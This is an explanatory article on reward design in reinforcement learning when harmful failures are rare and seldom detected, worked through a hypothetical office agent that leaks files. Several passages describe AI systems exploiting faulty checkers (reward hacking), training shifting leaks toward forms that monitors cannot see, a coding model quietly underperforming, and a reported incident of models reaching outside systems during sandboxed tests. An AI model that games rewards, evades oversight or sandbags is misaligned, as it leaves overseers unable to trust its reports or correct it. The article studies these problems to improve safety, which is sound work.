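# Reward design when the worst errors are rare and seldom detected

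## What are rare, undetected errors, and why does an ordinary reward miss them?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task and receives a number, called the reward, that records how well it did. Training then adjusts the system so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely, which means nobody has to write down the right action for every situation. Engineers train simulated robots this way, and AI companies use the same method on the language models behind chatbots and software agents.

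An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and the policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do at each step. For example, in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid body to stay on its feet. Each episode began with the body in some standing pose, the policy moved the joints, and the body earned reward for as long as it stayed up.

Reinforcement learning changes a policy only in response to the reward, so an error that doesn't affect the reward doesn't change the policy, however much harm it did. This is rarely a problem for common errors, because they affect the reward repeatedly. But some of the worst errors happen once in thousands of episodes, and usually nobody notices them.

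### An office agent that leaks files

Suppose a company trains an office agent, a language model that reads email, edits documents and sends files for an employee. Each completed task earns a reward of 1. Once in 10,000 tasks, the agent sends a confidential file to someone who should not have it. The company would give up 20,000 completed tasks to avoid one such leak, but it notices only one leak in twenty. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

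| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate: the share of episodes that contain a failure | p | 1 in 10,000 |
| Detection probability: the chance that someone notices a failure and it reaches the reward | d | 5% |
| Failure cost, in completed tasks | C | 20,000 |
| Training episodes | | 200,000 |

A failure here means the harmful act itself, whether or not anyone notices it. The true value of giving the agent one task is therefore 1 − pC = 1 − 2 = −1, so on average the company loses the value of one task each time it uses the agent. The reward is what researchers call a proxy reward, because it stands in for the true value, but it counts a leak only when someone sees it. Its average is 1 − pdC = 1 − 0.1 = +0.9, which has the wrong sign and makes the agent look well worth using.

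Over 200,000 training episodes, the agent leaks about 20 files. These leaks subtract 400,000 from the 200,000 that the tasks earned, but the company notices only about one leak on average, so it records a total of roughly 180,000. There is a 37% chance that nobody notices any of the leaks, in which case the company's record shows none.

A slower agent that checks every recipient never leaks, but it finishes only 85% of its tasks. Its value per task and its average reward are both 0.85. Anyone who chooses between the two agents by reward will pick the one that leaks, because the company detected only one of that agent's twenty leaks. It deducted the full 20,000 for that leak and nothing for the other nineteen, so the size of the penalty is not the problem.

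### Seldom happening and seldom noticed

A small p and a small d are easy to confuse because both make failures scarce in the record, but more data helps only with a small p. With ten times as many episodes, the company would see about ten leaks instead of one and could estimate the rate of *visible* leaks fairly well. That rate is pd, or 1 in 200,000, which is a twentieth of the true leak rate. More episodes of the same sort would make the estimate of pd more precise without correcting for the missed leaks.

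Now imagine a second agent that leaks once in 200,000 tasks, at a company that notices every leak. Its rewards look just like the first agent's, with an average of one recorded leak per 200,000 episodes, so no statistical analysis of the rewards alone can tell the two apart. Yet this agent is worth +0.9 per task, while the first is worth −1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) similarly shows that when a program, such as a test suite or an answer key, assigns the reward, what developers can observe during training is in general not enough to detect the errors that the program wrongly accepts. Telling the two agents apart requires information from outside the ordinary reward, and an estimate of d would be enough.

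Medicine has similar advice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool the results of drug trials, recommends that when a trial reports no serious side effects, they ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Even in a large trial, investigators who looked carelessly may have found no serious side effects because d was small.

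A serious failure can go unnoticed for months, and a search for such failures can still miss it. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. The company had found them by scanning well over 100,000 transcripts. The scan missed a fourth incident because it skipped a batch of transcripts in which the model could also reach the internet. That incident happened in January and was not found until August, about seven months later. A much wider search, through hundreds of millions of transcripts, then found no others as severe. These counts do not amount to a failure rate, since all four incidents came from one partner's misconfigured tests.

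Different fields have conflicting names for these errors. To a doctor reading scans, "positive" means that the disease is present, so an undetected tumour is a false negative. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) use the terms the same way in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They built a filter to block story sentences in which a character gets hurt, and a harmful sentence that passes the filter is a false negative. In research on answer checkers, the programs that mark a model's solutions to mathematics or coding problems, "positive" means that the answer is right, so *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response. The word *miss* covers both and means a failure that the checker passes as acceptable. If the company's checker is its only way of noticing leaks, 95% of the office agent's leaks are misses.

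### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Detection is low in many settings because the decision itself determines whether there is an outcome to check. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a lender that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. The lender had repayment records only for the loans that the officers had approved. It could check whether borrowers had repaid the loans that the model would have refused, but it had no such record when the officers had refused a loan that the model would have approved, because that loan was never made.

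Those refused applicants might all have repaid, or all defaulted, and the lender's data would be the same either way. Without further assumptions, the lender can compare the model with the officers only as a range, not a single number, and the range widens as the disputed group makes up a larger share of applicants. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

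The office agent has the same problem if a human reviewer reads only the episodes that an automatic filter flags. The reviewer can find the filter's false alarms but not the leaks it missed. The leaks that are caught also don't represent the rest, because they have features the filter can detect, such as "confidential" in a file's name. So d is an average over leaks that are easy to detect and leaks that are hard to detect, and for the hard ones it may be close to zero.

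A lender at least knows which repayment outcomes are missing from its data. In training, an episode that nobody reviewed usually gets a reward of 1, just as a clean episode does, so the unknown outcome is recorded as a success. Delay can have the same effect, at least for a time. Card fraud, for example, comes to light only days or weeks after the payment (Solozobov, 2026, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*).

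### How little a clean record proves

An average score hides rare failures even when every one of them is detected. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses data from more than 500,000 online applications for bank accounts, of which about 1% were fraudulent. A program that labels every application honest would be right almost 99% of the time and catch no fraud. The office agent scores higher still, because 99.99% of its tasks involve no leak. Halving the leak rate would raise that figure to 99.995%, a change most people would dismiss as noise, but it would raise the agent's true value from −1 to 0.

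A natural alternative to the average is to count failures, but a long test that finds none only limits how high the failure rate could be. If failures occur independently at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. So n checks without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons at a time when some were reporting new operations with no deaths or even no complications. After 300 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out, at that level of confidence, only a complication rate above 1 in 100.

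*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same calculation to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a model that answers all of them safely may still fail as often as once in 174. A model that fails once in 10,000 times would pass a test of that size without a failure about 95% of the time. It would pass a test of 10,000 prompts 37% of the time, and nearly 30,000 prompts are needed to bring the chance of a clean run below 5%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100. Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless, since they can detect more common failures. If a model fails once in 100 times, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of a clean run below 5%.

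These figures also assume that the checks are independent. Prompts written from a shared template tend to succeed or fail together, so 520 of them may tell us only as much as a far smaller number of independent prompts. Testers also tend to ask each question only a few times. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, repeated prompts many times and found differences between models that had not appeared in one to three tries.

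Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid agent. After training on nearly 300,000 episodes, the typical agent fell about once in 110,000. A tester who picked starting poses at random would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than the training used, for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall. They also compared 50 versions of the agent saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the results gave no reason to prefer any of those 36 to another.

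All of this assumes that the tester sees every failure. If the tester detects each failure with probability d, a clean record shows only that pd is below 3/n, so the bound on p is 3/(nd). The office agent breaks even at a leak rate of 1 in 20,000. To show with 95% confidence that the agent leaks no more often than that, the company needs 60,000 clean episodes if it notices every leak. If it notices one leak in twenty, it needs 1.2 million, and it can calculate that number only if it knows d.

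### When one error outweighs the gains

For most errors, none of this matters much. Suppose the office agent also garbles a table once in 100 tasks, and each garbled table cancels out the value of two completed tasks. The average value of a task drops from 1 to 0.98. The task is low-stakes because no single bad table matters much, and if tables get worse, the developers can retrain the agent before the damage adds up. Someone still has to notice the bad tables eventually, or the developers won't know to retrain it.

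In a high-stakes task, a single error can undo the gains from many successes. Ziegler and colleagues define the setting as one where the system must do its ordinary job well on average and also avoid some catastrophic failure, ideally without exception while in use. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash that is the car's fault outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving. A car that causes crashes more often than once in 100 million miles is then worse than no car. The office agent is a milder case, because the company could accept a leak every 100,000 tasks, which would still leave each task worth 0.8 on average. The agent's work is still high-stakes because one leak cancels the value of 20,000 tasks, and the agent completes only about 10,000 between leaks.

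Much of the research on high-stakes failures treats them as rare but recognisable. Ziegler and colleagues assume that an overseer can reliably spot a catastrophe in any example it is shown during training, even if checking every output in everyday use would cost too much. Under that assumption, the main difficulty is finding the failures. The office agent's developers have a further problem, because 19 of their 20 leaks are already in the training data with a reward of 1.

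## What does reinforcement learning do with an error it almost never sees?

The effect the office agent's one recorded leak can have on training depends on the rule that turns rewards into changes in the policy. For language models, this rule is usually a policy gradient method, which makes an output more or less likely according to its score.

The policy gives each possible output y a probability π(y), which depends on the model's adjustable numbers, written θ. After an episode, training changes θ by

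Δθ = η × (r − b) × ∇log π(y)

Here r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average of recent rewards, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The last factor is the direction θ has to move to make y more likely. The difference r − b is the advantage. A positive advantage makes y more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

In nearly all of the office agent's episodes, including the 19 unnoticed leaks, the reward is 1 and the baseline is close to 1, so training changes almost nothing. The noticed leak has an advantage of about −20,000, so training pushes hard against that one output.

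### A penalty one-twentieth of the right size

If the reward penalized every leak, the penalty would move θ by −ηC∇p per episode on average, where ∇p is the direction that raises the leak rate fastest. If the company notices only a random share d of the leaks, the average becomes −ηdC∇p. The average penalty for a leak is then equivalent to the value of 1,000 tasks instead of 20,000.

The same scaling follows from the method that *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) uses to train simulated robots. A supervisor watches the robot and can only press an emergency stop. The reward is −1 when the supervisor presses it and 0 otherwise, so the expected penalty for an action equals the chance that it triggers a stop. A supervisor who fails to press it in a share m of the cases that call for it multiplies every expected penalty by 1 − m. For the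 office agent, m is 0.95, so the factor is 0.05.

Shrinking a reward does no harm if every part of it shrinks by the same factor. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes experiments that replaced rewards with zero at random, up to 95% of the time. On average this multiplies the whole reward by a constant, so the best policy stays the same. Pronovost and colleagues also found that their method worked despite high rates of missed stops, but their reward contained only the stops and a term that favoured staying close to the robot's original policy.

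The office agent's case is worse because undetected errors shrink only the penalty, while the agent still gets full credit for finishing tasks. If d is the share of errors that are detected, its average reward is 1 − 2d. The slower agent that checks every recipient earns 0.85, so it scores higher only if d is above 7.5%. Multiplying the penalty by 1/d would restore the balance on average, but the company would need to know d.

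### How much of the update is signal

A correct average update is of little use if a training run seldom gets near it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single score per attempt carries very little information about what went wrong. If that score is also zero except when some event of probability P happens, then the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the length of the average update divided by the typical size of the update from one episode, is at most √P.

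If s is ∇log π(y), the penalty's part of the update is −Cs when someone notices a leak and zero otherwise (leaving out η, which cancels). Its average has length C × P × ‖mean of s over noticed leaks‖. Its typical size, measured as a root mean square, is C × √P × (root mean square length of s over noticed leaks). Dividing the average's length by the typical size cancels C and leaves at most √P, because the mean of a set of vectors is never longer than their root mean square length.

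For the office agent, P is pd, or 1 in 200,000, and √P is about 0.002, so the noise in one episode is roughly 450 times the signal. Averaging over N independent episodes multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √N, which gives 0.04 for a batch of 256 episodes and 1 for the whole run of 200,000. Even with all of its training data, the company has a penalty signal no larger than the noise. If it noticed every leak, the ratio for the run could reach about 4.5.

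The bound covers only the penalty, and ordinary variation in the task reward adds more noise. The ratio can also be lower than the bound when leaks happen in very different ways, because they push θ in different directions and their average is shorter. But the bound doesn't apply to a reward for something the agent does in every episode, such as checking the recipient.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) contains a similar result for rare successes. In its model, a task has many steps and is rewarded only if all of them go right, and the squared signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the chance of that happening. But training makes rare successes more common by reinforcing them, whereas it suppresses rare failures, so the signal from failures fades as the policy improves and they become even rarer.

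### What group normalisation does to the penalty

Many developers use a policy-gradient method called GRPO, for group relative policy optimisation. The model produces a group of G outputs for the same prompt, and training scores each one against the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that one output in the group loses C for a noticed leak and the other G − 1 all earn 1. The group mean is 1 − C/G. The leaking output is C(G − 1)/G below the mean, and each of the others is C/G above it. The standard deviation works out as C√(G − 1)/G. Dividing, the leaking output has an advantage of

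−[C(G − 1)/G] / [C√(G − 1)/G] = −√(G − 1)

and C has disappeared. In a group of 16 the advantage is −3.87 whether a leak costs one task or 20,000. Each of the other outputs gets +0.26.

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share r̄ of the group succeeds, a failure has an advantage of −√(r̄/(1 − r̄)), which is again −3.87 for one failure in 16. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which limits the size of the advantage to (G − 1)/√G in a group of G, or 3.75 in a group of 16 (Wang, 2026, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*).

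With C = 1, the leaking output's reward is only 0.94 below the group mean, and GRPO magnifies that about fourfold, to −3.87. With C = 20,000, the reward is 18,750 below the mean, and GRPO scales that down to the same −3.87.

The office agent's 200,000 episodes make 12,500 groups of 16, and about one group contains a noticed leak. In the others, every output earns 1, so every advantage is zero. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a more general bound, in which the signal-to-noise ratio rises with the square root of the group size G and with the spread of rewards for the same prompt, so there is no signal when those rewards are all equal.

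If the task rewards also vary, the group with the noticed leak causes another problem. Suppose ten of the other 15 outputs finish the task and five don't. In a group with no leak, the gap in advantage between finishing and not finishing would be about 2.2. A penalty of 20,000 raises the standard deviation to about 4,800, which shrinks the gap to 0.0002. All 15 outputs get an advantage of about +0.26, so that update reinforces the five that don't finish the task about as much as the ten that do.

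The division can also change which habit the agent learns. Suppose the company notices every leak, and the agent checks the recipient on half its tasks, where it never leaks and finishes 85% of the time. On the other half it skips the check, always finishes and leaks once in 10,000 tasks. In groups of 16, skipping the check gains about 0.46 in average advantage, and the leak penalty reduces that gain by only about 4.1 × 1/10,000, or 0.0004. Without the division, skipping the check gains 0.15 from finishing more tasks and loses 2 from leaks. So even with perfect detection, GRPO would teach this agent to skip the check, while the raw reward would teach it to check.

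### Should developers drop the division?

Experiments with small bonuses and penalties give some evidence that dividing by the spread of rewards within a group of attempts can harm training. Wang trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks and gave them a small bonus for predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group fails, only this bonus differs between attempts, and the division scales up its small differences to the usual size. Wang tried bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs ended with 0% or 1% of tasks completed. Removing only the division brought the agents back level with those that had no bonus.

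Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, saw the same collapse with a small penalty for long answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that began at about 72% on school mathematics problems fell to 8% with the division, averaged over four runs, and stayed at 72% without it. A 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems scored 0% with the division and 67.5% without it. All of these figures except the 8% come from single runs. The smaller model also avoided the collapse, reaching 75%, when Yu kept the division but ignored groups whose answers were all right or all wrong.

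*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping normalization. It shows that the spread of rewards for a prompt limits how sharply the training objective can curve there, so dividing by the spread makes steps smaller where the objective may curve sharply and larger where it is smooth. In the paper's experiments, normalization helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no clear difference at 7 billion. The proofs assume that each question has one correct answer and that rewards are 0 or 1, so they don't cover a penalty of 20,000.

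Without the division, one noticed leak would produce an update thousands of times larger than usual, which could damage the model's other skills. GRPO has a safeguard called clipping, which Zhou and colleagues analyse. Training stops pushing a word's probability down once it has fallen a set fraction below its value when the model produced the output. This limits the damage, but also the benefit of a bigger penalty.

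When a failure is rare and very harmful, it seems sensible to normalise the task rewards before adding the penalty, so that the penalty keeps its size. *Checking the Checkers* describes a precedent in methods that correct the reward for known checker errors. They apply the correction after the division in normalisation, because dividing afterwards would cancel the correction. But the penalty would still occur only about once in 200,000 episodes, and none of these experiments involved a failure nearly that rare.

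### Random checker errors mostly slow learning

Research on faulty answer checkers covers failures that are common and often missed. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model a checker that errs at random. The effect of training depends on J, the share of good outputs the checker accepts minus the share of bad outputs it accepts. If J is positive, training reduces bad outputs. If J is zero, nothing improves on average, and if J is negative, bad outputs come to dominate. The size of J determines how fast the outputs change. When they trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

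If the office agent's checker accepts all clean work and misses 95% of leaks, J is 0.05, the same as d. Because J is positive, training should in theory eventually remove the leaks. But if the checker also flagged more than 5% of clean tasks as leaks, J would be negative and training would make leaks more common.

"Eventually" can also mean a very long time. In Rad and colleagues' model, when the checker sometimes rejects good work, the share of bad outputs falls in proportion to 1/(J × time). Getting from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 therefore takes ten times as long as getting from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Each stage takes about 20 times as long when J is 0.05 as when it is 1.

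Other experiments also mostly show that training tolerates random errors. In one cited in *Checking the Checkers*, developers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, which J alone doesn't explain. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, misses also did more damage than false alarms at the same J. With J at 0.3, accuracy was 14.6% when most errors were misses and 16.0% when most were false alarms, compared with 20.8% with a perfect checker.

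### Misses that a policy can exploit

A policy can learn to produce a particular feature if the checker always accepts outputs that have it, but it has nothing to learn from errors the checker misses at random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of checker error by training Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could compute the right answers exactly, which let them deliberately add errors to the checker and still measure true accuracy.

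| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | OLMo3-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
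| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen's score fell by about three points when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random. It lost nearly its whole score when the checker accepted anything containing "python", because the model learned to write Python-like code and then give an arbitrary number. Accepting anything containing "certainly" did less harm because the model could put the word in front of mostly correct arithmetic. The checker that accepted near misses was passing almost 100% of wrong answers within about 50 steps. After that, nearly every output earned the same reward and learning stalled.

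A checker's error rate before training doesn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues restricted the checker that accepted near misses to those on one side of the right answer. It made fewer errors at the start, yet training ended up worse. How often the model already produced the feature the checker rewarded, and whether outputs with that feature tended to be right, mattered more. In one run the checker accepted any output containing "reason step by", a phrase in about 13% of the untrained model's outputs, and accuracy fell to 2%. When the phrase was "let me verify", which was in about 6%, accuracy still reached 89%. Outputs with either phrase were worse than average, but the less common one faded before training could reinforce it.

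Rejecting good work was much less dangerous. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then still improved at arithmetic.

The same split appears with checkers that nobody sabotaged. *Checking the Checkers* describes a language-model judge that tended to accept stock openings. During training, 94% of outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". But some leaky coding tests raised the training score without lowering real accuracy, and their errors did not grow over 800 steps.

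How far this carries over to the office agent is uncertain. In the arithmetic experiments, about 80% of the answers were wrong at first, so the models had many chances to discover what the checker would miss, whereas an agent that leaks once in 10,000 tasks has few. Of the 46 training studies *Checking the Checkers* reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model and none trained agents on long tasks with a faulty checker.

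### When a wrong reward does no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that some reward errors barely matter for a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed list of outputs. If the reward is wrong only for outputs the policy is very unlikely to produce, training produces almost the same policy as the correct reward would have. This holds even if training averages over every possible output, so the reason isn't only that sampling misses those outputs. An error can even help, because training may get stuck on a mediocre but common output, and scoring that output too low lets the policy move on to something better.

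"Harmless" here means that correcting the reward would hardly change the policy. That is the company's problem, because the agent would leak almost as often after training on a correct reward as on a wrong one. The proof also assumes rewards between −1 and 1. With a gap of 20,000 and a leak rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula's upper limit on the distance between the two trained policies is at least 1. No distance can be larger than 1, so the formula guarantees nothing.

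### Removing the leaks that someone can see

Training can change d, because d is an average over some leaks that are easy to notice and others that are hard to notice. Suppose the agent leaks in two ways. In type A, it attaches a file marked "confidential", and the company's filter catches 90% of these leaks. In type B, it pastes the file's contents into a message, and nobody ever notices. At the start of training, each type happens ten times in 10,000 tasks.

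| Per 10,000 tasks | Type A | Type B | True leaks | Recorded leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| After training, if pasting saves no effort | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| After training, if pasting is quicker | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

With a penalty of 20,000, a type A leak has an average reward of 1 − 0.9 × 20,000 = −17,999. A type B leak gets a reward of 1, the same as clean work. Given enough episodes, training removes type A leaks, but the reward does nothing to discourage type B leaks. If pasting also helps the agent finish tasks it would otherwise leave undone, type B leaks score better than careful work and training makes them more frequent. The 30 in the last row is invented, but nothing in the reward would stop it from rising.

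In both cases the recorded leak rate falls from 9 to 0, which looks like complete success. The filter hasn't changed, but training has removed the leaks it could catch, so detection falls from 45% of leaks to none. A value of d that the company measured before training would now be badly wrong.

But training against type A could also reduce type B if both leaks come from the same habit, such as not thinking about who will read the message. In the equations of Shang and colleagues, lowering the probability of one output also lowers the probability of others that the model represents similarly. The company would have to test whether a model treats an attachment and a pasted paragraph as similar.

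Pronovost and colleagues used a simulated supervisor that stopped a lunar lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. A policy that learned only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground altogether, which satisfied the supervisor but meant the lander never landed. Keeping the policy close to the original one, which already had some landing skill, fixed this.

A common failure can escape notice too, because d can be low even when p is not small. Suppose a coding model does worse work than it could on one kind of task, and its developers have a monitor check every transcript. A model that gives up on a problem without saying so can look much like one that found the problem too hard, so the monitor may miss nearly all of these failures.

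The developers could measure the gap by giving the model matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. If they rely on the monitor alone, an attempt the model abandoned gets the same reward as an honest failure, so training does not favor the honest failure.

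## What does a heavier penalty achieve?

The office agent receives a penalty for only one leak in twenty, so the obvious fix is to make that penalty twenty times as large. To judge this fix, we need to know how the right penalty would change the agent's behaviour. Research on classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as honest and fraudulent payments, gives an exact answer.

### How much risk is worth taking

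*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from a cost matrix, a table that gives the cost of each decision under each possible truth. The best decision has the lowest expected cost, even if that means treating a case as bad when it is probably good.

Let r be the risk that a case is bad. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss, each measured against the right decision for that case. Flagging the case costs (1 − r) × c_FP on average, and passing it costs r × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

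r > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because it annoys the customer. It earns 2% by approving an honest payment and loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent one. For a payment of $1,000, a false alarm costs $40 and a miss costs $1,020, so the bank should refuse the payment if the chance of fraud is above 40/1,060, or 3.8%. It should therefore refuse a payment that has a 95% chance of being honest.

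Now suppose the office agent can hand a task to a human, and a task done this way is worth 0.6 to the company.

| | If acting would not leak | If acting would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 1 | −19,999 |
| Agent hands the task over | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two entries in the bottom row are equal because the company gets the same result either way. Elkan found a published set of German credit data whose matrix mistakenly gave different entries to equal results. It entered a cost of 1 for refusing an applicant who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

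Handing over a safe task loses 0.4, and acting on a task that leaks loses 19,999.6. The threshold is 0.4/20,000, so the agent should act only when the risk of a leak is below 1 in 50,000. But if it learns from detected leaks alone, a leak lowers its reward by 1,000 on average. The threshold becomes 0.4/1,000, so it will act on any task with a risk of up to 1 in 2,500.

The gap matters when many tasks fall inside it. Suppose 30% of tasks involve outside recipients and leak 1 time in 3,000, while the rest never leak, so the average is still 1 in 10,000. An agent with the right threshold hands over that 30% and is worth 0.88 per task, while an agent that learned from detected leaks does every task itself and is worth −1 per task.

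Any such rule depends on how well the agent can estimate r. Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they come, then applying the threshold to its probability estimates. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, describe trying different thresholds on past cases and keeping the one with the lowest total penalty, which requires only that the cases be ranked correctly by risk. Neither method helps if the past cases are mislabelled. When 19 of every 20 leaks are labelled clean, the estimated risks are about twenty times too low, and the threshold that appears to give the lowest penalty is twenty times too lenient.

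Ling and Sheng also point out that frequency and penalty are interchangeable here, so doubling the share of bad cases has the same effect as doubling the penalty for missing one. Dropping 19 out of 20 leaks from the record is therefore like cutting the penalty for each leak to a twentieth, and raising the penalty twentyfold should undo it.

### Becker's argument for harsher punishment

Governments have a similar problem with crime, because the police catch only some offenders. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the chance of conviction and the punishment. If they care only about the average outcome, the amount of crime depends on the chance of conviction multiplied by the punishment. A government could then halve the chance of conviction and double the punishment without increasing crime. Since police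 and courts cost money, the cheapest policy would be to convict very few offenders and punish them very harshly.

Becker had evidence that real offenders don't behave this way. Estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States suggested that the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the punishment. In Becker's model this means that offenders like risk, and the best policy is then no longer to convict very few of them and punish them heavily. Judges and juries may also be less willing to convict when the punishment is harsh.

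For the office agent, Becker's trade means dividing the failure cost by the detection probability, which gives a penalty of C/d = 20,000/0.05 = 400,000. The company still notices only one leak per 200,000 tasks, so the penalty averages 2 per task, which is the true cost of the leaks. The threshold for handing over a task also returns to 1 in 50,000.

Policy gradient training fits Becker's simple case in one respect, because its average update depends only on d multiplied by the penalty. But a burglar can know the sentence for burglary without ever having been caught. The penalty changes the agent's policy only through episodes in which someone notices a leak. (Under GRPO even that fails, because the division cancels the extra factor of 20.)

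In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to finish the sentence "This man is a" without swearing. Standard reinforcement learning quickly made swearing less likely. Even with a classifier scoring every output, it then made little further progress, because the model so rarely produced a swear word to penalise.

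### The price of multiplying by 1/d

A penalty of 400,000 has the right average but is very noisy. In each episode it is 400,000 with a probability of 1 in 200,000 and zero otherwise. Its variance is

400,000² / 200,000 − 2² ≈ 800,000

so its standard deviation is about 894, against a mean of 2. The standard error of an average over N episodes is 894/√N. To get it down to 1, which is still half of what the company wants to measure, takes about 800,000 episodes, four times the whole training run.

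If the company noticed every leak, the penalty would be 20,000, the mean would still be 2 and the standard deviation would be only 200. Reducing the standard error to 1 would then take 40,000 episodes. In general, the variance is about pC²/d, so halving the detection probability d doubles the number of episodes needed for the same standard error.

With 200,000 episodes, the agent's apparent value depends on a handful of chance events:

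| Leaks noticed in the run | Chance | Apparent value per task, penalty 20,000 | Apparent value per task, penalty 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.9 | −1 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.8 | −3 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.7 or less | −5 or less |

The slower agent that checks every recipient is worth 0.85. With the original penalty, the company would prefer it only after noticing two or more leaks, which happens 26% of the time. With the heavier penalty, noticing one leak is enough, and the company chooses correctly 63% of the time. A still heavier penalty would not raise this figure, because in the other 37% of runs the company notices no leak to penalise.

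### When no multiplier works

The multiplier can't help with leaks that nobody notices. If d is zero, C/d is undefined, and any penalty the company picks averages zero. An overall figure for d can hide such leaks. For the agent that leaked by attaching files (caught 90% of the time) and by pasting text (never caught), overall detection was 45%, so the company would divide C by 0.45. The average penalty would then be 40,000 for an attached file, twice what it should be, and still zero for pasted text.

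Not knowing d is nearly as bad. The office agent earns the same rewards as an agent that leaks a twentieth as often and is always caught, but the right penalty is 400,000 for the office agent and 20,000 for the other. If the company assumes d is 5% when it is actually 1%, the average penalty is 0.4 instead of 2, and the agent appears to be worth +0.6 per task. Even a correct estimate of d goes out of date as training removes the leaks that are easy to notice.

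### A limit instead of a price

A company that can't put a price on a leak could set a limit on leaks instead. Safe RLHF does this for language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of outputs and then scores new ones. Safe RLHF adds a second model that scores how harmful each output is. As Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, set it out, training solves

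maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ τ

where E means the average and τ is the limit. (There is also a term that keeps the model close to its starting point.) A Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't go below zero, turns the limit into a penalty. Training adjusts the policy to increase

E[reward] − λ × (E[cost] − τ)

and after each update it raises λ if the measured cost is above τ and lowers it if the cost is below. So λ acts as a price that rises until the policy respects the limit.

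This can fail badly when few leaks are detected. Suppose each leak counts as 1 towards the company's limit of one leak in 100,000 tasks. The office agent leaks once in 10,000 tasks, ten times the limit, but the recorded rate is one in 200,000, half the limit. Training therefore lowers λ towards zero, and the penalty for leaking disappears. A fixed penalty of 20,000 would at least have stayed in place.

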